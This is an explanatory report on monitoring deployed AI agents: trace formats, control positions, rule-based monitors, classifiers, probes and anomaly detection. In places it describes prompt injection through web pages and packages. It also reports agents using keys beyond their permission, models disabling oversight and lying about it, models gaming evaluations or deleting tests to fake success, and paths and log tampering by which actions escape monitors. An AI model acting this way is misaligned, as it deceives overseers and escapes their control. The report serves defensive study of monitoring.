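# Automated monitoring, continuous evaluation and adaptive safeguards for deployed AI agents

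## What is a deployed agent, and what does monitoring it involve?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent can edit files, run programs, send messages and move money, often for hours while nobody watches. A deployed agent is one in real use, working with real files and accounts. Monitoring it means recording what it does and judging whether its actions are safe, so that a person or an automated system can step in when they aren't. Agents work too fast and in too many places for people to follow each step, so much of the monitoring has to be automatic.

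According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from scientists in several countries, agent releases accelerated sharply in 2025, and the agents became more autonomous. Agents also increasingly use "action" tools, which directly edit files, run code or execute financial transactions, so a mistake can now delete a file or make a payment. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026 these tools rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

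### One run, from instruction to pull request

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent that the company's calendar software crashes on 29 February and asks for a fix. The model inside the agent can only produce text, so it requests operations by writing tool calls. The harness is the program around the model that passes it context, carries out its tool calls and returns the results.

The model might start by requesting the file that handles dates, which the harness reads and returns. The model writes a correction and has the harness run the software's tests. They fail because a library is missing, so the model requests a package, which the harness downloads from a public collection and installs. The tests now pass, and the model has the harness open a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the team's shared code.

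An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results in a run, and the trace is the stored record of it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the two words as synonyms in its engineering guidance on testing agents, where a trace is complete by definition. The distinction matters in deployment because a trace may be incomplete. For example, the harness may store the command that installed a package but not what the package did afterwards. Anthropic does distinguish the record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may say at the end of a run that it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

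Safety can also depend on the order of steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, represents an agent's plan as a sequence of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ), each with the state of the world just before it, and treats a safety property as a condition on the whole sequence. One such condition is "Authentication must precede data access." Coding agents routinely read configuration files and send network requests, but an agent that reads a configuration file and then sends its contents to a stranger's server has committed theft.

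### What can go wrong

In user misuse, the person giving the instructions intends the harm. The programmer might ask for a package that looks like a calendar library but copies passwords. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from over 100 independent experts. It describes users who get around a model's refusals by splitting a harmful job into innocuous requests, sometimes across separate conversations. A monitor that reads one request at a time has little evidence of this kind of misuse.

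In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a 2025 case in which a web page contained hidden instructions for Comet, Perplexity's agent, to open a user's banking site and extract the login details. The coding agent could encounter the same attack in the documentation of the package it installs. Bengio and colleagues note that defending against prompt injection is hard because the hostile text comes from sources that neither the user nor the developer controls.

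An agent can also exceed its instructions without an attacker. For example, an agent that lacks permission to merge its own fix might find an administrator's key in a configuration file and use it. Bengio and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and later made false statements about it. Because that wording pushed the models hard, the experiments are evidence that the behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary work.

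Agents can also make simple mistakes, such as installing a similarly named package instead of the right one or deleting the wrong folder. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a documented case in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to a third-party tool.

These labels describe causes, but a monitor mostly observes behaviour. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Srikumar and Nguyen, who report the incident, do not say whether the cause was an attack, an overreaching agent or a mistake. A monitor would not have needed to know the cause to raise an alarm, but the people responding would have needed it to decide what to do. They may close a malicious user's account, whereas a poisoned web page calls for blocking the source and checking every other agent that read it.

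### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test agents before release. These tests are worthwhile, but Bengio and colleagues identify an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in the tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

Chance is part of the reason an agent can pass its tests and still fail in deployment. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that an AI system may behave differently each time it receives the same input. Passing a test once therefore doesn't show that the system will pass it every time. A failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 tests, but at 10,000 runs a day it will occur about ten times daily.

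The rest of the gap comes largely from drift, meaning changes in the agent, its users or its surroundings that make earlier test results misleading. The agent's tools may change, for example. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues held in 2025 said it was hard to keep up with vendors who add features to products already in use. A coding agent that passed its tests when it could only propose changes poses a different risk once an update lets it publish them.

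Users give agents tasks that testers did not include. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Attackers also adapt. When developers train models to resist known attacks, attackers look for others, and researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

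The model's behavior can change too. Developers replace the model with newer versions, and even an unchanged model may behave differently in deployment than it did in testing. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A test that finds no problems may therefore partly reflect the model's recognition that it was being tested.

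Long runs make these problems worse. An agent with ten plausible actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences ahead of it, and no test suite can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Long runs are also harder to monitor. Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring during execution the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but they find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. The limits of testing are a reason to monitor agents after release, but they do not show that monitoring works.

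### The operating cycle

Monitoring is a cycle of recording, detecting, reviewing, responding and updating. Suppose the package the coding agent installed contains a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it by uploading a file of access keys to an unknown address.

Monitoring starts with recording, because nobody can examine what the harness did not store. Recording is also expensive. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank whose agents handle client onboarding, keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical, and the records are split among several companies that do not share them. Rao and colleagues found in the literature that activity logs can contain personal data that the law forbids companies to pass on without consent, so some of these companies may not be free to share their records.

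To detect problems, a monitor might apply a fixed rule, such as one against uploads to unlisted addresses, or use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or classifies another model's behaviour. Some monitors also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Running these checks on everything costs money. Anthropic's classifiers for spotting policy violations in model outputs at first added 23% to computing costs. This fell to about 1% after the company began running a cheap check on all traffic and kept the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky. Srikumar and Nguyen relay these figures, which are Anthropic's own.

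Somebody then has to review the flag. The upload might be theft or a backup that the programmer asked for, and telling them apart can require knowledge of both the work and security. Reviewers could also be overloaded, as many are in cybersecurity. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure of 71% of staff in security operations centres experiencing burnout, amid thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

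If the alarm is genuine, the response might be to stop the run, cancel the exposed keys and reject the pull request. Bengio and colleagues also list milder options, such as logging the event or filtering the harmful content.

In the last step of the cycle, updating, the company blocks the package, writes a test that replays the attack, and changes the harness so that the agent can no longer reach the keys by installing a package. OpenAI's developer guide *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* describes this kind of loop, in which developers collect real traces, gather human and model feedback on them, turn the feedback into repeatable tests, and then change the harness. An adaptive safeguard is one that its operators revise in this way while the system stays in use.

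### Monitoring, evaluation and safeguards

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement after deployment, including evaluation. For agents, a narrower definition is more helpful because watching, testing and preventing support different claims. Monitoring means observing real use, and can establish, for example, that an agent uploaded a file of keys on Tuesday. Evaluation measures behaviour on chosen or sampled cases, before or after release. A tester might plant hostile instructions in 200 packages and count how often the agent obeys. A safeguard prevents, limits or reverses harm, such as a harness that cannot connect to unlisted addresses. These categories can overlap, since a monitor that can block an action is also a safeguard.

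Some engineers would rather rely on constraints than monitoring, but a useful agent needs access that an attacker can try to abuse. A coding agent, for instance, must reach the shared code to open a pull request. This limits the use of constraints such as sandboxing, which confines an agent to an environment from which it cannot directly affect the outside world. Srikumar and Nguyen argue instead that relying on constraints requires someone to predict the failures, while monitoring is meant to catch the failures nobody predicted. That is a little overstated, because some constraints also prevent unforeseen failures. An agent with no network connection, for example, cannot leak keys over the network, even by a route nobody predicted.

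Blocking individual actions can also fail, because agents may turn to other unsafe routes. This happened in a study, reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, of agents carrying out transactions with tools. The safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents got under 5% of their tasks right without breaking a safety rule along the way. The finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

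Synchronous monitoring checks an action before it takes effect, so the harness holds the upload until the monitor clears it. This can prevent harm, but it makes the agent wait. Asynchronous monitoring reviews actions after they have taken effect, so the keys may already have been uploaded by the time anyone reads the alert, though the company can still cancel them. OpenAI's monitor for its own internal coding agents is asynchronous, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that lower latency could eventually allow it to check actions beforehand.

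### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor can miss harm or raise a false alarm. Imagine 100 runs, of which 10 are truly unsafe:

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs (10) | 8 caught | 2 missed |
| Safe runs (90) | 9 false alarms | 81 correctly passed |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe, here 10%. Real harm is usually much rarer than that, and precision falls with the base rate even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

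The table's entries can be single actions or whole runs, and error rates for the two are not interchangeable. A monitor that judges each action in a run of 300 actions has 300 chances to raise a false alarm.

### Three kinds of coverage

Error rates describe only the cases that a monitor examines. Traffic coverage is the share of agent runs that reach a monitor. A company may monitor every run in its official harness and still miss the agents that employees use through personal accounts. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops raised this problem. A company may also choose to lower its traffic coverage by monitoring only a sample of low-risk work so that it can watch high-risk work closely.

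Action coverage is the share of an agent's actions within a run that a monitor or control can check. If the harness reports the command that installs a package but not what the package's code then does, action coverage is incomplete even when the company monitors the whole run.

Threat coverage is the range of harmful behaviours that a monitor or test suite can detect. A monitor built to catch stolen keys may miss an agent that deletes a test to make its bug fix look successful.

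A gap in any of these can offset good performance in the others. For example, if a monitor receives only half of the runs and catches 90% of the unsafe ones among them, it catches 45% of all unsafe runs, assuming they are equally common in the other half.

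## Which of an agent's actions can a monitor see?

Which actions a monitor can see depends on where it gets its records. When the coding agent from the calendar example installs a package, the installation leaves records with the model provider, in the harness, on the network and in the operating system, each covering only part of what happened. Packages can run their own scripts during installation. Suppose this package's script, rather than the agent, reads a file of access keys and sends it to an unfamiliar address.

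### What each source records

Model inputs and outputs are the text that passes between the harness and the model. Here the input includes the error message from the failed tests, and the output includes a tool call with the package's name. These records show what the user wanted and what the model requested, but a request doesn't prove that the harness carried it out or show what happened on the machine. A company can collect these records at a model gateway, a server that relays requests to models. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for a company that sells such a gateway, cautions that a gateway gives an incomplete picture of an agent because local tool work never passes through it.

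The chain of thought may contain the reason for the installation, such as that the tests need a date library. It is the only source that might reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. However, the text may be unavailable, and common trace formats do not expose hidden reasoning. A trace can then include the number of tokens (units of text) the model used for reasoning, but not the reasoning itself.

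Harness logs can contain the install command, its start and end times, and whatever it printed. The harness can link the command to the user's session and to any approval the user gave. The script's actions do not appear in the logs unless the script printed them.

A tool gateway relays calls from the harness to tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to agents. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. With each call, the gateway receives the tool's name and full arguments. If the harness runs the installation as a command on its own machine, the gateway receives nothing. If the company offers installation as a tool on a server behind the gateway, the gateway receives the package's name but has no record of the script.

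Network logs typically record addresses, times and amounts of data, so they would show both the download and the script's connection to the unfamiliar address. Encryption usually hides the content, so stolen keys would look the same as a harmless crash report of the same size. Actions that stay on the machine, such as deleting a folder, do not appear in these logs.

Operating-system events come from the kernel, the part of the operating system that handles requests to start programs, open files and make connections. On Linux, a sensor can record these events with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. During the installation, the sensor could record that the script started, opened the key file and connected to the address, but it would not record why the installation took place or what the script sent.

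Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports that Sysdig, which sells kernel-level monitoring, finds that the kernel records about seven processes for every action an agent writes in its log. The figure comes from a product announcement and has no sample size or method. One ordinary install command can start several processes, so the figure doesn't mean that agents hide six actions out of seven.

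### How timed records become a trace

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for records of software activity. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation and has a name, a start time, an end time and a set of attributes. Each span also carries its own identifier, the identifier of the trace it belongs to, and the identifier of its parent, the operation that it is part of. With these, software can arrange the spans of a run into a tree. The calendar fix might look like this:

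```
invoke_agent calendar-fixer          0–70 s
├── chat                             0–5 s
├── execute_tool run_command         5–20 s
├── chat                             20–26 s
├── execute_tool run_command         26–40 s
├── chat                             40–44 s
├── execute_tool run_command         44–59 s
├── chat                             59–64 s
└── execute_tool open_pull_request   64–70 s
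```

Each `chat` span is a call to the model. The installation is the tool call that starts at 26 seconds, between two runs of the tests. Trees can have more levels than this one. Sentry's *AI agent observability* gives an example in which one agent hands its work to another through a tool call, and the second agent's spans sit beneath that call.

Spans from different systems join the same tree only if requests between those systems carry the identifiers. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry*, the documentation for its model gateway, explains that an application can send trace and parent identifiers with each request so that the gateway's span attaches at the right place. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing traces, requires a conversation identifier on every span to group the records of one agent session.

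OpenTelemetry also publishes semantic conventions, which fix the names and meanings of attributes. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the operation's name on a tool span and recommends the tool's name and the call's identifier. The arguments and the result are opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. With default settings, the three `run_command` spans above differ little except in timing. A monitor could establish that the agent ran a command for 14 seconds but could not tell an installation from a deletion. For the span covering the whole run, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* similarly calls for the agent's name, version and conversation identifier where available, but leaves the messages and the system instructions opt-in.

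The current conventions for generative AI are unfinished. Wang reports that the project moved them into a separate repository in June 2026, where they had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August. *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), a practitioner's article from 8 October, still describes them as unstable. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in each of the last releases before the move, such as conventions for MCP in version 1.39 and a span for multi-step workflows in version 1.41.

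Renaming attributes is a safety problem as well as a nuisance. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system`, which identified the model's provider, with `gen_ai.provider.name`, while Cloudflare's documentation uses a third name, `gen_ai.model.provider`. Fngi warns that a dashboard that filters on one name can lose data after a software update without any error message. A monitor with the same filter would stop receiving those records and raise no alarm, just as if the agent were behaving well. Fngi's remedies include converting names to one standard on export and regularly checking that the expected volume of data arrives.

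Traces also exist only where somebody has written code to produce them. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that for each new agent framework, engineers have to find places to attach the recording code, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. The project is now testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work under engineers' review. Some developers supply the traces themselves. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began offering OpenTelemetry traces from its platform in a public beta in October.

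### Fifteen paths and eight positions

A trace can look complete and still omit actions that no recording code was in a position to capture. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) set out to measure this for runtime controls, software that checks an agent's actions against a policy while the agent works. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight positions for a control, and worked out what should happen for each pair of path and position.

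An action is "checked" if it crosses a point where the control applies its policy. It is "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and "bypassed" if neither happens. Some outcomes depend on how a company has connected its systems.

One of the eight positions is a baseline with no control. Three use a tool gateway. The simplest gateway checks calls to tool servers that use HTTP. Another adds a network filter that blocks direct outbound connections, and the most extensive also routes local tool servers through the gateway. Three more positions are inside the harness: its own permission system, that system combined with a gateway, and a policy engine that inspects the values passed to tools. The last position is the kernel. The table gives the predicted outcomes for the most extensive gateway, the harness's permission system and the kernel.

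| Path by which an action takes effect | Gateway with network filter | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inside the harness, affecting only memory | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| Harness process acting directly on files or connections | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Program that the harness launches | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Process that continues after its tool call ends | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
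| Direct network connection | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Local service that acts or relays a request | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Tool server reached over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Local tool server reached through pipes | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Local tool server reached by another local channel | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
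| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Task handed to a scheduler or background service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Model output that the harness acts on without a tool call | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

The simplest gateway checks one of the 15 paths unconditionally. The most extensive gateway checks three and prevents one. Each harness position checks five, and the kernel checks 13.

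A monitor at any position below the kernel misses five paths: direct operations by the harness process, local services, tasks handed to a scheduler, processes that outlive their tool call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Combining a gateway with harness permissions doesn't help, because these paths pass through neither. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining such controls adds information to inspect but no coverage. That is true for checking, but their table also shows that the network filter prevents direct connections that harness permissions miss, so adding the filter gives a company some protection.

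An action can count as "checked" even if the harness checks only the command that starts it. The harness launches the package installation, so it can check the install command, but that one decision also has to cover everything the package's script does before the command finishes. If the script leaves a process running afterwards, the harness makes no further check on it. The boundaries between paths are also debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give the file-editing tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example of direct operations, although a harness can ask for approval before it runs an editing tool.

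### What the measurements found

To test their predictions, Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions in each of the eight arrangements. They replayed the actions through Pi, a real harness, without a language model, so that every run was the same. Before each measurement, they confirmed that the control was working by checking that it blocked a test action. Tracee, an eBPF sensor, recorded what reached the kernel, and the researchers compared its records with the control's own. When the control reported denying an action, they checked the kernel record for signs that the action had happened anyway.

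Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight were file writes, process launches, direct network connections and attempts to read credentials. In its simplest position, a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checked only the HTTP tool calls. Adding the network filter blocked two direct connections. Harness permissions combined with the gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. According to the table, harness permissions should check programs the harness launches. They appear to have missed the process launches in this test because those came directly from code in the harness process. The workload did not use the ordinary path for launched programs.

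ActPlane, the only kernel-level control the study tested, checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one. It missed all seven tool calls, and it missed one network message because of a documented gap in its hooks, the points in the kernel where it attaches its checks. The kernel's 13 out of 15 is therefore an upper limit for a control with every necessary hook, and ActPlane fell well short of it. Harness permissions with a gateway checked the seven tool calls, so combining them with ActPlane should cover 14 of the 15 actions, though the study did not run them together.

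The counts were stable where the researchers repeated the runs. A second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same results as Pi with the simplest gateway, and several arrangements gave identical counts on two types of processor. But the workload used only four of the 15 paths: direct operations, direct network connections, HTTP tool calls and local tool calls through pipes. The researchers predicted the outcomes for the other 11 from the design. Of the five paths that escape every position below the kernel, the runs tested only direct operations.

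The list of paths may also be incomplete. The researchers compiled it by studying real harnesses and discussing candidates with two AI models, which is reasonable but cannot prove that there are no other paths. The study does not measure whether controls make good decisions, and a badly configured policy could check the theft of the keys and still allow it.

### More actions, less meaning

Monitors at different positions record different details of the same event. In an example from Toyoda and colleagues, an agent reads a file called `/data/r.txt`. The gateway records the name of the tool, `read_file`, and the tool's arguments, which include the file's path. The kernel records the path and the process that opened the file, but not the tool, session or task. Kernel records also include activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

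Toyoda and colleagues found that most existing products monitor agents from positions with narrow coverage, and that gateways were the largest group. ActPlane was the only kernel-level control they could find for their tests. They based most of this classification on documentation rather than measurement, but the pattern makes sense because gateways produce readable records and are easier to install. A kernel sensor has to run on the same machine as the agent, and ActPlane failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions they tried.

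For the package installation, a monitor needs both kinds of record. The harness log would contain a plausible request for a date library, while the kernel would record a process opening a key file and connecting to an unfamiliar address. The monitor has to link that process to the install command before it can recognise that a date library had no reason to read keys. AgentSight, a research system that Toyoda and colleagues describe, attempts this by matching model traffic with kernel events. Matching was easier in *guardscope* than it would be in deployment, because the researchers chose the files and addresses beforehand and knew which action would touch which target. A monitor on a busy machine has to infer that connection from timing and from which process started which.

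### The cost of storage

The storage needed to record a run grows quickly as the run gets longer, partly because each model call usually includes the conversation so far. If a run has n calls and each adds k tokens, storing the full input of every call takes about k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. At 300 calls and 1,000 tokens per call, that is about 45 million tokens, whereas storing each new piece of text once takes 300,000. Companies can avoid most of the repetition by keeping the text in a separate store and putting references to it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with large volumes of data.

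Companies can also save money by keeping only a sample of their records. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where companies learned to log only a fraction of data packets, such as one in 1,000. That works well for estimating traffic, but a company that keeps one agent run in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of having no record of a particular theft. It can avoid much of this problem by sampling only low-risk work and keeping full records of the rest, if it has judged correctly which agents are risky.

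OpenTelemetry advises supplying a few attributes, such as the operation's name, at the start of a span so that software can use them to decide whether to keep the span. The operation's result isn't available at that point, so it can't inform the decision. A company could instead keep full records briefly and delete the uninteresting ones after a monitor has read them. This costs more but lets the monitor examine whole runs.

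### Whether the records are reliable

An agent that can change files on its machine may be able to change its own log, whether on purpose or while clearing disk space. Sysdig claims that a compromised agent cannot reach its kernel-level records, and its chief technology officer, Loris Degioanni, argues that an agent can misreport a tool call but cannot rewrite its interactions with the system. A kernel record doesn't depend on what the agent reports, but an agent that gained administrator rights might switch off the sensor or delete records stored on the machine. Sending records promptly to a system that the agent cannot write to reduces the risk of tampering for both harness logs and kernel records.

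In *Guardscope*, Toyoda and colleagues treat a control's own log as claims to check against an independent kernel sensor that the control cannot select or modify. Each action carries identifiers, so invented ones can be detected, and the software labels any run without the sensor as self-reported and unverified. Degioanni similarly suggests treating a mismatch between a deployed agent's report and its recorded actions as a warning sign in itself.

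### The privacy of recorded conversations

The records that help a monitor most are often the most sensitive. A user's conversation with an agent may include medical details or unreleased business plans, and the output of a command may include passwords. If the harness log stores the contents of every file the agent reads, it may copy access keys into the monitoring database, where an attacker could also find them.

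By default, OpenTelemetry records no instructions, inputs or outputs, whereas Cloudflare lists prompts and responses among the data that its gateway exports. Developers who use OpenTelemetry and need this content can put it directly on the spans, which the project considers best suited to settings such as testing before release, or keep it in external storage with separate access controls. OpenTelemetry recommends that the software that uploads conversations to this storage run whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so a company that retains 1% of its spans could still be storing every conversation.

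Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared trace format to include privacy protections from the start, covering what companies log, who can read it and how long they keep it. Removing sensitive text can also remove evidence. If an agent uploads stolen access keys and a filter deletes them from the record before the monitor reads it, the theft may look like an ordinary network request. Replacing each key with a label such as "credential removed" keeps the key secret but still lets the monitor see that a credential was leaving the machine.

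## How does a monitor decide that behaviour is unsafe?

Suppose the records of the package installation are complete and show the programmer's request, the install command, a process that opened a key file, and a connection to an unfamiliar address. None of these is labelled as theft, so a monitor needs a way to judge whether the behaviour was unsafe. It can compare the records with rules written in advance, learn from labelled examples, look for departures from normal activity, trace where each part of an action came from, or ask a language model.

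### Fixed policies

A fixed policy applies a rule, such as "block connections to addresses outside this list", to one proposed action and some facts about the current state. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (in the paper's example, a bank transfer), a check (whether the recipient is outside the family) and an enforcement (asking the user for confirmation). A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or make the model reconsider its plan.

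When a fixed policy raises an alarm, an engineer can read the rule behind it. Fixed policies are also fast. AgentSpec's checks took about 3 milliseconds to evaluate on coding tasks that lasted 25 seconds on average.

To test the rules, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds, such as posting sensitive files online. They report intercepting over 90% of risky code, but their detailed results show that the rules flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run code, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent ran code that lacked the flaw it had been told to include. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run. They had written the rules from the dataset's descriptions of the risks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would catch risks that nobody has described.

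Fixed policies tend to fail in cases their writers did not list. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of risky code in cases the model had not been shown. However, a rule protecting critical configuration files could miss files that the examples hadn't named. Another rule, meant to stop a household robot from spilling liquids, banned all pouring, including watering plants. Language models in general struggle to turn requirements into formal rules. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of model-written translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning.

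### Temporal rules

A policy about single actions cannot express "after", so it cannot single out a new connection that comes shortly after the agent reads a key file. A temporal rule can:

```
G ( trigger → ¬F[1,k] completion )
```

`G` means "at every step of the run", the arrow means "if this, then", `¬` means "not", and `F[1,k]` means "at some point within the next k steps". The whole formula means that whenever the trigger occurs, the forbidden completion must not follow within k steps. The notation comes from linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences.

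Suppose the trigger is reading a key file, the completion is connecting to an unlisted address, and k is 5. If the agent reads the file at step 12, the rule forbids the connection from step 13 through step 17. Software can enforce this with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The read starts a five-step countdown, and the machine raises an alarm if the agent connects during the countdown.

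The rule misses a connection at step 18. A larger k would catch it, but would also flag more harmless pairs. The result also depends on how finely the records divide the run. If the package's script reads the keys and uploads them during a single install command, a rule over tool calls has only one step to examine, while the same rule over kernel events can match the read and the upload as separate steps.

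### Does the variety of attacks limit these rules?

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, argues that no fixed set of temporal rules of manageable size can catch attacks that are varied enough. Suppose each attack follows one pattern, meaning one pairing of trigger and completion, and each rule catches one pattern. If p₁ is the share of attacks that follow the most common pattern, p₂ the share for the next, and so on, then n rules are limited by

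recall ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

A single rule can reach 90% recall if 90% of attacks follow one pattern, but eight rules cannot exceed 8% if attacks are spread evenly over 100 patterns. Zhang measures this spread with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Entropy is 0 bits when all attacks follow the same pattern and log₂ m bits when they are spread evenly over m patterns.

Zhang derived eight rules from 847 attack trajectories collected with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and then ran the same attacks against eight models. The rules caught 75% of attacks on DeepSeek's chat model, where the entropy was 0.19 bits, and 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it was 2.81 bits. Across the eight models, the correlation between entropy and recall (the share of attacks caught) was −0.87. New rules derived from the Gemini attacks did not improve recall, which Zhang takes as confirmation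 that the limit lies in the attacks rather than the rules.

The inequality is correct under its assumptions, but one of them, that each rule catches only one pattern, does not hold in general. The rule "After reading any secret, do not contact any unlisted address" covers many pairings of secrets and addresses. A single AgentSpec rule about what a robot may pour liquid onto prevents 96 risky scenarios. Zhang's own definition allows a trigger to be a set of actions.

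The experiment does not test the inequality properly either. Zhang extracted the patterns from attacks the monitor had missed, whereas recall is measured over all attacks. A monitor that misses more attacks may miss a wider variety of them, so low recall could be causing the high entropy rather than the reverse.

The Gemini figures also conflict with one another. Zhang sorts 135 missed attacks into seven clusters of six to nine attacks each, plus 81 attacks that fit no cluster. Those sizes give an entropy of about 5.9 bits. The published figure is 2.81 bits, which is what seven equal clusters would give if the other 81 attacks were left out. The eight largest groups contain 41% of the attacks, not the published 27%. With either percentage, the ceiling is far above the 6% that the monitor achieved, so the ceiling cannot explain why the new rules brought no gain.

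The results do support the more modest claim that narrow rules derived from attacks on one model can transfer badly to another. Broader rules would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. Zhang had to switch off two of the eight rules because they flagged more than 5% of harmless tasks.

### Trained classifiers and activation probes

A classifier learns to distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour using examples labelled by people or other models. It usually takes text, such as a user's request or a tool call, and outputs a score. The operator sets a threshold, and anything that scores above it counts as unsafe. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an example. A classifier can recognise a harmful request even when the wording matches no written rule, but it may fail on inputs that differ from its training examples.

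A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe needs very little extra computation. However, using one requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model over the internet don't have.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe they tested computes

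score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the list of activations for the j-th of n tokens and w is a list of weights learned in training. The averaging causes trouble in long inputs. Suppose 50 tokens of a prompt are harmful and score 10 each, while the rest score 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 5, but in one of 900,000 tokens it is about 0.0006. An agent's context fills up with files and tool results, so this weakness is especially relevant to agents.

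Taking the highest token score instead of the average keeps a few high scores from being diluted by many low ones, but then any one of a million tokens can set off a false alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. They trained it only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

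| Detector | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Attacks disguised in a narrative missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| One probe that uses only maximum scores | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe, with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe handles length well but misses over 40% of the disguised attacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote by working a harmful request into a story. It also misses 26% of attacks that build up over several turns of conversation. The researchers set each probe's threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users is harmful. Different weights would change these error rates.

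Google now uses probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment. But their study covers user inputs rather than agent actions, and it does not examine whether a probe could flag an agent's run partway through.

### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection compares an agent's behaviour with records of normal runs and flags whatever would be improbable among them, so it needs no description of an attack. One method uses a Markov chain, a table of how often each kind of step follows another. ProbGuard, a research system that Zhang cites, learns such chains from harmless traces. The monitor would flag the upload if, after opening a configuration file in past runs, the calendar agent had almost always run tests or edited a file, and had contacted a new address only once in 1,000 times.

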